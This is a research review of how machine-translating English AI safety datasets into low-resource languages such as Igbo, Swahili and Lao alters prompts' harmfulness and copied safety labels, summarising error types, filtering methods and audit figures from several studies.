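# Translation errors in safety datasets for low-resource languages: how often they occur, how they affect safety labels, and how far refinement removes them

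## How does a safety label end up on a translated text, and when is it wrong?

A safety dataset is a collection of texts used to test or train how a language model handles harmful material. Most entries are prompts that a user might type, and each has a safety label, such as harmful or benign, a harm category, or a level of severity. Most of these datasets are in English. To test a model in a language such as Bengali or Igbo, researchers commonly machine-translate the English prompts and give each translation the label of its source. This is called label copying, and it is reliable only if the translation is as harmful as the original. If translation changes how harmful a text is, the copied label is wrong, and the error can't be detected from the resulting safety score.

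The concern is mainly with low-resource languages because they have little of the digital text that translation systems and language models learn from.

### What a safety dataset holds

A prompt's safety label determines whether a model's answer is scored as correct, because a model should refuse harmful prompts and help with benign ones. XSTest, an English test set, contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them. Refusing one of the safe prompts counts as an error known as over-refusal.

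Other datasets use finer labels. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) sorts 45,000 entries in 12 languages into five domains, such as explicit content or privacy and property, and 23 subtypes. It also gives each entry one of four severity levels: L3 for severe crimes or a high risk of harm, L2 for medium-risk or universally acknowledged toxic material, L1 for potential harm or controversy, and L0 for ordinary prompts that a model is likely to mistake for risky ones. With four levels, a translation can make a label wrong even if the text is still harmful, for example by lowering its severity from L3 to L2.

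*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets from June 2018 to December 2024 and found that 113 of them (78.5%) were exclusively in English. Ten were exclusively in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. One dataset was automatically translated from English and covered 106 languages, while the other 143 together covered 31. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications from 2020 to 2024 and found that the language gap in LLM safety research was still growing.

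Cost is one reason to translate an existing safety dataset. Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025), in *CultureGuard*, point out that a culturally informed safety dataset is expensive to collect because it needs expert annotators from each region. Translation is much cheaper. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, translated seven English test sets (five of safety prompts and conversations, two of mathematics) into 11 languages, producing about 23,000 translations at a projected cost of about $97 before repairs. They deliberately kept each item's source label and identifier in every language so that they could compare a model's behaviour on the same item in, for example, English and Thai.

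Copying a text's label to its translations multiplies labels quickly. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that the XSafety benchmark expanded 2,800 queries into 28,000 "annotated instances" in ten languages through machine translation and two rounds of professional proofreading. In a random inspection of a tenth of the data, more than 99% passed. This is careful work by the standards of the field, but proofreading checks the translation without labelling the text afresh.

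Mustafa and Wu (2026) reviewed 37 benchmarks in *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* and found that only two consisted wholly of translations from English. Eight consisted of native writing, two of synthetic text, and the remaining 25 mixed these methods. Some teams also relabel the entries. Ning and colleagues had four language models assess the severity of each entry, then had human reviewers revise the assessments.

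### Two places where translation enters a test

A safety label can become wrong before the model is tested, when a prompt is translated from English. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, translated 296 harmful requests into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, and recorded how often a model agreed to fetch a web page in response. They recognized that if the translation weakens a request's harmful intent, the model may reasonably comply, and the study then records a safety failure that didn't happen.

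Translation may also be used after the test, to help decide whether a model's answer in a language such as Swahili is harmful. Researchers usually leave this decision to a judge model, a language model that grades texts. Judge models tend to work best in English, so one solution is to translate the answer into English first. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, cites work in which translating a text and then classifying it beat multilingual classifiers in most low-resource languages. But a mistranslated answer can receive the wrong label, just as a mistranslated prompt can. When Nawal and colleagues had the same judge model grade a sample of answers both in the original language and in English translation, the two labels did not always agree.

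In Al Sahili and colleagues' study, the judge model read each answer in the language it was written in, but read the prompt in the original English. If the translation had altered the prompt, the judge graded the answer against a question the tested model had not been asked.

### Meaning errors and label errors

A meaning error is a translation fault that changes what the text says or asks for, whether or not it changes how harmful the text is. A label error occurs when the label copied from the source text no longer fits the translation. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone, as the invented examples in this table show.

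| | Copied label still fits | Copied label is wrong (label error) |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning kept | "How do I sneak into a cinema without paying?", labelled harmful, comes out as the same question. | "I have just turned 18. Where can I buy a beer?", labelled benign where the legal age is 18, comes out accurately in the language of a country where it is 21. |
| Meaning changed (meaning error) | "How do I sneak into a cinema in Leeds without paying?", labelled harmful, comes out with Lyon in place of Leeds. | "How do I make sure my dog does not bite the postman?", labelled benign, loses its "not". |

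Joshi and colleagues make the same distinction in their quality control. They were building training data for a guard model, a classifier that marks prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and they considered a changed safety label more harmful to that data than a changed meaning. A sample with a small shift in meaning is still a good training example if its label is right. This ranking is reasonable for a classifier but less suitable for a test that compares languages item by item, because a prompt with a different target or a missing condition is a different test question, even if it is equally harmful.

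*SEATauBench* (2026), which translates tests for customer-service agents into Southeast Asian languages, makes much the same distinction outside safety. It classes a translation issue as minor if it affects only the wording and as major if it can change the correct action or result.

A translation error can change a request's meaning without removing its harmful intent. Nawal and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro as an independent judge of 296 requests translated into Igbo. It rated 74.0% as fully preserving both the meaning and the harmful intent of the English, and 93.6% as fully preserving the harmful intent. So about three quarters of the translations that failed the first test had errors in meaning but kept the harmful intent. The exact figures deserve caution because they are one model's judgments of Igbo text, but reporting only the stricter test would make the safety labels look far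 worse than they are.

In the beer example, the translator has done nothing wrong. Laws and customs differ from place to place, so a label that an annotator assigned with one country in mind may not hold in another. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, similarly notes that the same model output may be low-risk in one setting and dangerous in another. Better translation cannot fix this kind of label error, so someone has to relabel or adapt the text.

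### Ways of translating a prompt

Dedicated machine translation systems, such as Google Translate or the open models OPUS-MT and NLLB, only translate. General language models can also translate, and they accept instructions about tone and purpose, but their safety training is a disadvantage in this field. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) reports that they often refuse to translate unsafe text, whereas Google's cloud translation service typically does not. The study therefore used a guard model to identify the unsafe samples, about 5% of the data, and translated all of them with Google's service. Joshi and colleagues chose that service partly for the same reason.

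Instructions can help keep a language model from toning down a text when translating it. *CREST* (2025), a project on safety classifiers for many languages, used dedicated translation systems for most high-resource languages and prompted other models to avoid "over-cleansing" the text. It still warns that translation may lose subtle cultural cues and so affect how toxic a text appears.

People can also translate the text themselves or correct a machine translation, and *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) describes both methods. For Yoruba, a native linguist corrected a draft from Google Translate. For Nigerian Pidgin, which has no standard spelling and mixes freely with English, a native speaker translated from scratch. All the translators were told to preserve the harmful intent and not to soften any prompt.

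Transcreation translates a text and also adapts its names, idioms and references to the target culture while keeping the intent, so that the prompt reads as if a local had written it. Ning and colleagues also adapted currencies, dates, addresses and telephone formats. Joshi and colleagues made their cultural changes in the English text, before translation, because the open language models they considered were weaker in other languages. They then had several models label each adapted text again and kept only the texts whose majority label matched the original label. Because transcreation changes some details on purpose, a reviewer who compares the two texts word for word may mark a replaced city as a translation error even if the safety label still holds.

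### Ways of checking the result

Back-translation means translating a translation back into the source language, often to check it. It lets a person or model with no knowledge of Igbo check an Igbo translation by comparing two English texts. Joshi and colleagues used it to check labels by having a guard model label both the English original and the back-translated English, then discarding every sample for which the two labels differed. However, the second translation adds errors of its own, so good samples may also be discarded.

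Quality estimation scores a translation without comparing it to a reference translation. Al Sahili and colleagues ran a quality estimation tool, CometKiwi, on most of their collection, but used the scores only to rank items within a language. The scores are not calibrated across languages, so averages of 0.81 for Arabic and 0.86 for Bengali do not mean that the Bengali translations are better.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) is a scheme that lists translation errors by type and grades them by severity. It came out of an EU-funded project, and Lommel (2013) presented it as a master catalogue of over 100 issue types, from which users pick those that suit the job. *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024) describes its two parts, the error typology and a scoring model that converts error counts into a number. Ning and colleagues used a version with three grades.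 A critical error inhibits comprehension of the text, a major error disrupts the flow but leaves the text understandable, and a minor error does neither. The MQM scoring guide *Preliminary Stage* adds a neutral grade and sets default penalties of 0 points for a neutral error, 1 for a minor one, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text with one major error and three minor ones therefore gets 8 penalty points.

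W3C's *MQM Terminology* defines the severity of an error by its effect on the usability of the text, without reference to harmfulness. If a translated question about a dog and a postman loses its "not", it may still be fluent, and a reviewer who grades only by ease of comprehension has no clear reason to call the error critical.

### What counts as a low-resource language

The term "low-resource" has no fixed meaning. Mustafa and Wu distinguish shortages of training data, of tests designed for the language, and of institutions and annotators to produce either. None of these depends much on the number of speakers. Studies commonly class Bengali as low-resource, for example, though it has about 230 million native speakers.

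Most studies classify languages as low- or high-resource by the amount of text available, but they measure it in different collections. Ning and colleagues used the distribution of languages in CommonCrawl, a public archive of web pages, to class Malay and Bengali as low-resource, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Hungarian and Serbian as medium, and Vietnamese and Czech, like English, as high. Nawal and colleagues used mC4, a multilingual collection of web text, and formed only two groups. The higher-resource group contains Chinese, with 39 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and Hindi, with 24 billion. The lower-resource group contains Swahili, with 1 billion, Haitian Creole, with 0.2 billion, Lao, with 0.1 billion, and Igbo, with 0.09 billion. English has 2,733 billion, over a hundred times as much as Hindi and about thirty thousand times as much as Igbo.

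Studies differ on whether Hindi counts as low-resource. Al Sahili and colleagues discuss it among the lower-resource languages, together with Bengali, Persian and Turkish. Differences within a group can be as large as those between groups. Swahili, for example, has about eleven times as much text in mC4 as Igbo. An error rate measured in Malay may therefore be a poor guide to the rate in Igbo, even though both languages are called low-resource.

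## In what ways does translation change how harmful a text is?

A faulty translation can make a prompt milder, make it more harmful, or leave it without a request. These faults have different causes, and a check that finds one kind can easily miss another.

### Refusals in place of translations

When a language model refuses to translate a harmful prompt, the software may save the refusal as the translation. The dataset then contains a sentence like "I can't help with that", labelled harmful. Almost any model will respond safely to it, because it contains no request.

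*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a technical report on a guard model trained on prompts in 46 languages, describes a refusal that was mistaken for a translation. The developers used language models to translate their English prompts, then searched the results for typical English refusal phrases. One model refused in Swahili, so the search missed the refusal, and it passed with a harmless label. The label was arguably right, since a refusal is harmless, but the entry was no longer something a user would type.

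The developers then switched to a filter that compares meanings. It converts each output into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards the output if its similarity to any of 16 standard refusal phrases in several languages is above 0.72. Refusals in other languages scored 0.85 to 0.95 and real translations scored 0.40 to 0.61, so the threshold falls in a wide gap. On the harmful prompts, refusal rates were typically 5% to 20% per language, and higher in low-resource languages.

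Discarding refusals leaves gaps in the dataset, which may differ between languages. *MultiSlav* (2025), a study of translation between Slavic and other languages, ran two older models on a standard set of ordinary sentences. GPT-3.5 returned nothing in 109 cases (0.55%) and PaLM-2 in 23 (0.12%), all involving subjects such as drugs or explosives. An English sentence about an exploding apartment was translated correctly into Polish but triggered the content filter when the target language was Czech.

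The choice of translator also matters, because some models refuse to translate more often than others. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) tested whether translating posts in 17 languages into English helps to detect toxic ones. Llama 3.1 8B, a small general model, refused less often in every language after fine-tuning (further training) on translation examples. Annotators checked a sample of the texts that the original model had apparently refused and found that the fine-tuned version had translated all of them.

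The refusal counts are less reliable because an automatic detector produced them. Annotators confirmed all the sampled refusals in German and Thai, but only 75% in Malayalam and 40% in Levantine Arabic. The study is inconsistent on Ukrainian, with 70% in its table and a perfect result in its text. It also used GPT-4o, Gemma 3 and the dedicated translation system NLLB as translators, but compared refusals only between the two versions of Llama. Fewer refusals did not always make the translations more useful. Toxicity detection improved in only 11 of the 17 languages, mainly high-resource ones.

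Refusals are one reason some dataset builders prefer Google Translate to a language model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used Google Translate for a set of harmful questions, and human proofreaders agreed with about 97% of the translations in a sample of 100 prompts. Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) also started with Google Translate in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, then had native speakers correct the output. Other builders use language models. *CREST* used GPT-4.1 for low-resource languages outside the Indian group, and the HaloGuard developers used a model for African languages that had translated sensitive content without refusing.

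### Softening and formal language

A model that translates a harmful text instead of refusing may still tone it down. Suppose the source is "How can I ruin my neighbour's lawn without getting caught?" and the translation asks how to settle a dispute with a neighbour about his lawn. The translation no longer contains the harmful request, but it is fluent and on the same subject, so it looks much less suspicious than a refusal.

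The HaloGuard developers had a second model reject translations that made the request milder, sanitized its content, hedged the user's intent or reduced the prompt to a summary. All of these changes make the prompt less harmful, so a "harmful" label copied from the source may no longer fit.

Language models also tend to translate everything into clean, formal prose. The HaloGuard report describes translations that turned terse internet requests into polished sentences and removed the slang from slang-heavy ones. The translation may still make the same request, but an insult or threat can lose much of its force, which matters in a dataset that grades severity. To prevent this, the developers had the model first identify the source's register (its level of formality), tone and voice, and then translate in the same style. They also told it not to formalize, complete or "improve" the text.

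### Slang, slurs and idioms

*Translate, then Detect* points out that slurs and taboos often have no direct equivalent in another language, and that people who post toxic text mix languages, vary their spelling and disguise words. A translator may replace an unfamiliar slur with a neutral word, which makes the text less harmful, or with a cruder one, which makes it more harmful.

Literal translation can also make a text more or less harmful. "Where can I buy weed?" becomes harmless if the translation refers to garden weeds. "Kill it in the market", an example of harmless figurative language from the HaloGuard report, becomes violent if the translation is about killing an animal at a market stall. Benign prompts written to resemble harmful ones, like those in XSTest, are especially prone to this error because they often use a violent word in a harmless sense.

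### Missing, changed and untranslated words

Often a few words determine whether a request is harmful, so omitting them in translation can make the request more or less harmful. "How can I read my partner's messages without her knowing?" becomes much milder if the translation drops "without her knowing". Dropping "with her permission" from "How can I read my partner's messages, with her permission?" makes the request more worrying.

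*Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026), a report on Meta's translation system for more than 1,600 languages, gives examples of translation errors in ordinary text. One translation changed a cucumber to a tomato, another changed euros to dollars, and a third left out the "man" in "Sorry man". Automatic quality scores penalized such errors too lightly because almost every other word was right. In a safety prompt, the one wrong noun could be the target, the substance or the method.

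A translation may also leave a word in English, for example because the translator has no term for it in the target language. If the harm depends on that word, a reader who knows no English cannot tell what the request is. A model trained mostly on English may still recognize the word, which can make the prompt easy for the model to refuse.

Some English-looking words are correct translations, though. Oppong and colleagues' dataset contains two Swahili versions of a request for help with opening a fake bank account. The literal version uses *bandia* for "fake", and the version adapted by native speakers uses *feki*, which Swahili borrowed from English. A reviewer who marked *feki* as untranslated would be wrong, since the version that uses it is the more natural one.

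Translation models sometimes produce their whole output in the wrong language. Alastruey and colleagues found that all the models they tested tended to do this, and they adjusted most of their scores to account for it. A less obvious error is translating into Modern Standard Arabic when the task requires Egyptian Arabic. The result is readable but a poor test of how a model handles everyday Egyptian speech.

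### Repetition and other broken output

A model that is weak in a language may repeat the same words. The HaloGuard developers found repeated tokens in over 27% of one provider's Yoruba output. These texts passed the refusal filter because they did not look like refusals, but they were useless as prompts.

The developers therefore added a filter that divides the number of different words in a translation by the total number of words and rejects the translation if the result is below 0.40. A ten-word output with only three different words scores 0.30 and fails. The filter also rejects any output in which a pair of neighbouring words repeats four or more times, and it skips texts shorter than eight words. In a pilot with five languages, it caught all the broken output the developers had observed and wrongly rejected nothing in Tamil, Czech or Greek. It cannot detect nonsense that uses varied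 words.

A final audit checked for other failed translations. Sometimes the model had translated its instructions instead of the prompt, or returned only a short reply such as "None" or "N/A". Broken text of any kind makes a label copied from the original prompt meaningless, because the text no longer contains a request to label.

The risk depends on the language and the translation system. When Alastruey and colleagues translated English Bible text into 1,560 languages, quality fell to nearly random after about 300 to 400 languages for other systems and after about 1,200 for their own, Omnilingual MT. Human raters also scored translations of ordinary texts in 18 directions from better-resourced to less-resourced languages, on a scale where 5 is perfect. The strongest competing system averaged 1.61 and Omnilingual MT averaged 2.99, which is still well short of reliable translation.

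### Toxicity that the source lacked

A translator can also add an insult or swear word that has no counterpart in the source, which researchers call added toxicity. For example, "The man next door is a bit slow", said of someone who walks slowly, might be translated with a word for "stupid". Added toxicity mainly affects the accuracy of benign labels, since a harmful prompt with an extra insult is still harmful.

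*No Language Left Behind* (2022), which introduced Meta's NLLB translation models, released lists of toxic words in 200 languages so that researchers could look for toxicity in translations. A follow-up, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), examined 164 of these languages and linked toxic output to translations that drew little on the source text. This suggests that toxicity can arise when a system relies little on the source and instead picks words that are likely to follow those it has already written.

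By 2026, Meta's researchers were using a classifier called OmniTOX to look for toxicity. Alastruey and colleagues report an average score of 0.86 across 30 languages, on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 means the classifier separates toxic from non-toxic text perfectly. OmniTOX accepts text in 1,600 languages, but they had no labelled data to test it in the others.

They calculate added toxicity by subtracting the source's toxicity score from the translation's. Because the classifier scores some languages higher than others even on harmless text, they first adjust each score by subtracting that language's average score on non-toxic sentences. They flag a translation if the classifier gives it more than a 20% probability of being toxic and the difference exceeds a threshold, which is usually set separately for each pair of languages.

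Across 207 languages and four systems, this method flagged 0.04% to 0.07% of translations from English and 0.25% to 1.10% of translations into English. The researchers conclude that the systems reliably preserve the toxicity of the source. But they tested only non-toxic sentences, which they acknowledge may seldom trigger the problem.

They also distinguish added toxicity from deleted toxicity, where the translation is less toxic than the source. They measure only added toxicity, partly because users of translation systems complain about it more. Deleted toxicity is at least as important for safety datasets, and a test on non-toxic sentences cannot detect it. The low rates therefore suggest that translation rarely makes benign prompts toxic, but they don't measure how often it makes harmful prompts milder.

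### References that carry harm in only one culture

An accurate translation can be more harmful than its source where laws or customs differ, as with the earlier question about buying a beer at 18. Adapting the text can also remove harm. "Where can I buy fireworks in Boston?" is about something illegal, because Massachusetts bans private fireworks, but it becomes an ordinary shopping question if an adapter replaces Boston with a city where anyone may buy them.

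*IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, replaced prompts that relied on very local idioms, legal systems or satire. If a prompt still could not be translated, it was left out of that language's set. A manual review of 720 prompts in 12 languages led to 28 replacements. A translated dataset also lacks any harms that the English dataset never covered. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026) cites work on Chinese models that identified risks missing from English benchmarks, including political sensitivities and local forms of misinformation.

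*Lost in Translation?* (Shukla, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of harm survive translation best. Its benchmark, CompositeHarm, has 280 English prompts. Half are structured attacks, which hide a harmful request behind devices such as role play, and half describe harms in context, such as fraud or misinformation. NLLB translated the prompts into five Indian languages, and student reviewers fluent in each language corrected the meaning, cultural fit and structure of the attacks. Three models then answered the prompts, and a judge model recorded whether each answer was a refusal and whether it was harmful.

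| Language | Refused | Harmful answer | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3% | 4.7% | 56.0% |
| Hindi | 43.8% | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Marathi | 40.7% | 10.4% | 48.9% |
| Assamese | 29.9% | 10.2% | 59.9% |
| Gujarati | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.0% |
| Kannada | 21.4% | 21.1% | 57.5% |

The rate of harmful answers was more than four times as high in Gujarati and Kannada as in English. Shukla and colleagues report that it rose more steeply for structured attacks than for contextual harms, and conclude that changes in sentence structure undermine safety training more than changes in context, but they give no table of results for the two types of prompt. They also note that the contextual prompts contributed little to either rate because they mostly produced off-topic or invented answers, so a low rate of harmful answers to these prompts is poor evidence that translation preserved their meaning.

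The last column weakens another of CompositeHarm's conclusions, that the many answers that were neither refusals nor harmful are a sign that safety breaks down in Indian languages. The paper describes the share of such answers as much smaller in English, but by its own figures it is 56% in English, the same as in Gujarati and higher than in Hindi. CompositeHarm shows that models behave differently on translated prompts, but it includes no relabelled prompts, so it doesn't show how much the prompts' harmfulness changed.

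It also has only one version of each translation. Oppong and colleagues' dataset, LoDNA, has two, so literal and culturally adapted prompts can be compared in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the literal translations, then rewrote them as people in their communities would naturally phrase the request, keeping the harmful intent. They reviewed each other's work and settled disagreements by discussion.

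The researchers then examined the internal activations of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In English, they subtracted the average activation for safe prompts from the average for harmful ones, which gives a "refusal direction", *r*(en). They calculated the same difference for each African language, *r*(lang), and measured how much of the English direction it contained:

retained component = [*r*(en) · *r*(lang)] / [*r*(en) · *r*(en)] × 100%

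A value of 100% means the full English signal is present, and 0% means none is. The value was below 10% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language. The exception was Swahili in Llama 3.1, at 27.3% for literal prompts and 27.7% for adapted ones. Adapted prompts retained less of the signal than literal ones in 10 of the 12 combinations, but the difference was never much more than 3 percentage points. The models' average probability of beginning a standard refusal was 1.05% for literal prompts and 1.15% for adapted ones. Cultural adaptation thus had no consistent effect on these models.

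This may be partly because the models handled the languages too poorly to respond to cultural details in the prompts. Qwen 2.5 replied to a question in Twi with a statement in French that the text appeared to be Wolof, and Mistral answered one in Amharic with strings that were not real Amharic words.

Careful adaptation by native speakers can also introduce errors, and some adapted prompts differ in meaning from the literal ones. One English prompt asks whether a business can sue a competitor for defaming it online. The adapted Hausa version says, roughly, "We will sue an enemy of ours who is spoiling our name online", which is no longer a question. Another prompt asks about a stereotype of American Indians, but the adapted version refers to people of India born in America. The researchers describe the model's answer, which was about India, as irrelevant or confused, but the adaptation had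 changed which group the prompt was about.

### Which faults lower harm, raise it or make a text unusable

| Fault | Lowers harm | Raises harm | Makes the text unusable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal to translate | | | Yes |
| Softening | Yes | | |
| Mistranslated slang, slur or idiom | If a harmful sense is lost | If a harmless phrase is taken literally | |
| Omitted detail | If the detail made the request harmful | If the detail made it harmless | |
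| Untranslated word | | | If the request depends on it |
| Repetitive or broken output | | | Yes |
| Added toxicity | | Yes | |
| Culture-bound reference | If the target culture accepts it | If the target culture forbids it | |

If a dataset labels texts only as "harmful" or "benign", translation can make a label wrong only by changing whether the text is harmful. Softening therefore mainly makes "harmful" labels wrong, while added toxicity mainly makes "benign" labels wrong.

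Whether translation errors make a measured failure rate too low or too high can depend on what is being tested. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested a model on 75 machine-translated prompts in each of five languages and found 35 unsafe answers out of 375, compared with none out of 75 in English. It treats this result as a lower bound because the prompts were machine-translated, citing evidence that English-centred guard models perform much worse on fully localized African-language prompts. That is plausible for harmful prompts, because softened or broken translations would hide failures. The same reasoning would not hold for a test of over-refusal, because if translation made a benign prompt harmful, a justified refusal would be counted as a mistake.

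## How often are translations of harmful content wrong, and how does the rate differ between languages?

Published error rates for translated safety data range from under 1% to 71%. Differences between languages explain part of this range, and differences in what counts as an error explain at least as much. Igbo had the worst results in the most detailed audit. About one in four requests translated into Igbo had changed in meaning or intent, but only about one in sixteen had lost any harmful intent.

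### An audit of 296 harmful requests

For that audit, Nawal and colleagues took requests from HarmBench, an English collection of harmful tasks. GPT-5.1 mini translated the requests into Chinese, Hindi, Swahili and Igbo, and GPT-5.4 mini translated them into Lao and Haitian Creole.

Two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, compared the Chinese, Hindi, Swahili and Igbo versions with the English. A translation passed if it kept the requested action, target, method, constraints and level of detail, and added no refusal or warning. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then applied a stricter test to the four lower-resource languages, passing a translation only if it fully preserved both the meaning and the harmful intent.

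| Language | Translator | Passed by GPT-4.1 | Passed by GPT-4o | Passed by Gemini | Harmful intent kept (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | GPT-5.1 mini | 100.0% | 98.0% | not checked | not checked |
| Hindi | GPT-5.1 mini | 99.7% | 99.0% | not checked | not checked |
| Swahili | GPT-5.1 mini | 96.3% | 92.9% | 91.2% | 98.0% |
| Igbo | GPT-5.1 mini | 93.9% | 86.5% | 74.0% | 93.6% |
| Lao | GPT-5.4 mini | not checked | not checked | 88.5% | 97.6% |
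| Haitian Creole | GPT-5.4 mini | not checked | not checked | 96.6% | 100% |

Igbo has the lowest figure in every column. The stricter test covers no high-resource languages, so the near-perfect results for Chinese and Hindi may be partly due to the easier test.

All the percentages refer to the full 296 requests, although the paper's wording is ambiguous for harmful intent: it gives those figures as shares "of these translations" directly after the pass rates, which could mean only the translations that passed. But every translation that passed had, by definition, kept its harmful intent, so the share among those would be 100%. The Swahili figure for Gemini is instead 98.0%, which matches 290 out of 296 and no whole number out of the 270 requests that passed. Applied to all 296 requests, the percentages give the following counts.

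| Language | Failed Gemini's test | Lost harmful intent | Failed but kept harmful intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo | 77 | 19 | 58 |
| Lao | 34 | 7 | 27 |
| Swahili | 26 | 6 | 20 |
| Haitian Creole | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| All four | 147 | 32 | 115 |

Meaning errors that left the harmful intent intact outnumber losses of intent by 115 to 32, or about 3.6 to 1. The ratio is between 3 and 4 to 1 in Igbo, Lao and Swahili. Igbo has about three times as many failures as Swahili and about three times as many losses of intent, so losses of intent seem to rise with the number of failures. Haitian Creole has no losses of intent, but it has only ten failures, and the pattern in the other languages would predict only two losses among them.

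For a dataset labeled only "harmful" or "benign", the rate at which translations lose harmful intent is the better estimate of the label error rate. This estimate may be slightly too high, because a request that has lost some of its harmful intent can still be harmful. For a dataset that grades severity, it may be too low, because a request can keep its harmful intent but belong at a lower severity level.

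The audit included only harmful requests, so it can't show how often translation makes a benign prompt harmful. It also provides little evidence about how often models refuse to translate harmful prompts. As a check on their main results, Nawal and colleagues had GPT-5.4 mini translate the requests into Hindi and Igbo, and it refused none of the 592. The models that the HaloGuard developers used, however, regularly refused harmful prompts.

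### Longer texts from the same study

Nawal and colleagues also translated 296 web pages that gave direct help with the harmful tasks. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o again compared the translations with the English, and the gap between languages almost disappeared. The Igbo pages passed slightly more often than the Chinese pages, at 99.7% versus 98.0% with GPT-4.1 and 98.6% versus 97.3% with GPT-4o.

The pages and requests were translated differently, so this result doesn't show that long texts are easier to translate into Igbo than short ones. The full GPT-5.4 model, a stronger translator than the one used for the requests, translated the pages in pieces of up to 6,000 characters, under instructions not to summarize, refuse or add warnings. Software checked the pages for refusals, repetition, missing text and abrupt endings, and sent any page with one of these faults back for another attempt. The requests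 had no comparable repair step.

The test was also easier to pass. The judges checked whether the page still covered the same harmful subject, action or target, and technical detail. A wrong noun in one paragraph of a long page may affect none of these, but in a one-sentence request it can change the target. Because the translator, the repairs, the text and the test all changed, we can't tell from the comparison which raised the pass rate.

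### Checks by native speakers

A language model that judges Igbo text may misread it, so human checks are a useful comparison. Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed ones in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned small language models on harmless text in nine languages and measured whether the models became more willing to answer harmful prompts. They used translation in three places and had native speakers review the translations in each.

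Researchers translated 440 harmful prompts from English with Google Translate, and native speakers read every prompt and rewrote any inaccurate ones. The description of this review doesn't say how many prompts needed rewriting, which would have directly measured how often the translation was wrong.

NLLB translated the models' answers into English so that a judge model could score them. Reviewers checked 100 of these translations per language. A translation counted as accurate if it had the same meaning as the original answer.

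The third set was the harmless training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash translated 1,000 entries, each with an instruction, an answer and sometimes an extra input, and native speakers graded a tenth of them. They graded an entry "accurate" if every part had the right meaning, "partial" if most of it was right but it had small errors, such as a word left in English, and "inaccurate" if at least one part had the wrong meaning.

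The table also gives each language's resource level, on a published scale from 0 to 5 that reflects how much labelled and unlabelled data is available online.

| Language | Resource level | Answers accurate in English | Training data accurate | Training data partial | Training data inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4 | 99% | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Danish | 3 | 95% | 81% | 17% | 2% |
| Portuguese | 4 | 94% | 86% | 13% | 1% |
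| Spanish | 5 | 92% | 72% | 27% | 1% |
| Greek | 3 | 92% | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Chinese | 5 | 91% | 87% | 12% | 1% |
| Irish | 2 | 74% | 57% | 26% | 17% |
| Tagalog | 3 | 74% | 59% | 39% | 2% |

Between 91% and 99% of the translated answers were accurate in six languages, compared with 74% in Irish and Tagalog. With 100 translations per language, many of the differences among the six could be due to chance, but the drop to 74% is too large for that. About one in four of the Irish and Tagalog answers given to the judge model therefore had the wrong meaning.

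Some of the errors may come from the original answers rather than from NLLB. Models with at most 4 billion parameters wrote those answers, and a small model's Irish may be so poor that no translator could recover a clear meaning from it.

Irish and Tagalog look identical in the first test but differ in the training data. Irish had serious errors in 17% of entries, far more than any other language. Tagalog had serious errors in only 2%, about the same as Danish and Greek, but small errors in 39%. A reviewer initially found a similar problem in Hindi, where many English words remained in the text. Hawkins and colleagues then told the translator to use everyday Hindi and avoid English, so Hindi's figures probably reflect a second attempt that the other languages didn't get.

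### Smaller checks of harmful prompts

Other studies report a single figure for all languages or check only a few dozen prompts per language. The 97% agreement in *When Safety Speaks a Language* is an average over Chinese, German, Arabic, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Russian and Hindi, with no figures for individual languages. The average would be 97% even if agreement were 79% in one language and 100% in the other six. All seven languages have more text available than Igbo or Lao, so the figure is also a poor guide to low-resource languages.

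*IndicSafe* provides a human baseline because native speakers translated its prompts. Of the 720 prompts reviewed, 28 (3.9%) were replaced. The rate was lowest in Gujarati, at 1 of 60 (1.7%), and highest in Tamil, at 5 of 60 (8.3%). With so few prompts, this difference could easily be due to chance, since 5 of 60 is compatible with a true rate from about 4% to 18%. The reviewers also considered tone and cultural plausibility, so some of the replaced prompts may have been accurate translations.

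Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Lost in Translation*, translated about 15,000 harmful prompts into French, German, Spanish and Italian. In early trials, general language models sometimes answered a prompt instead of translating it. The researchers therefore translated each prompt with three other systems and kept the translation that a quality estimation tool scored highest. Google Translate supplied 67% of the final translations, TowerInstruct (a language model built for translation) 21% and OPUS-MT 12%. They dropped the 0.2% of prompts for which no translation reached a minimum score.

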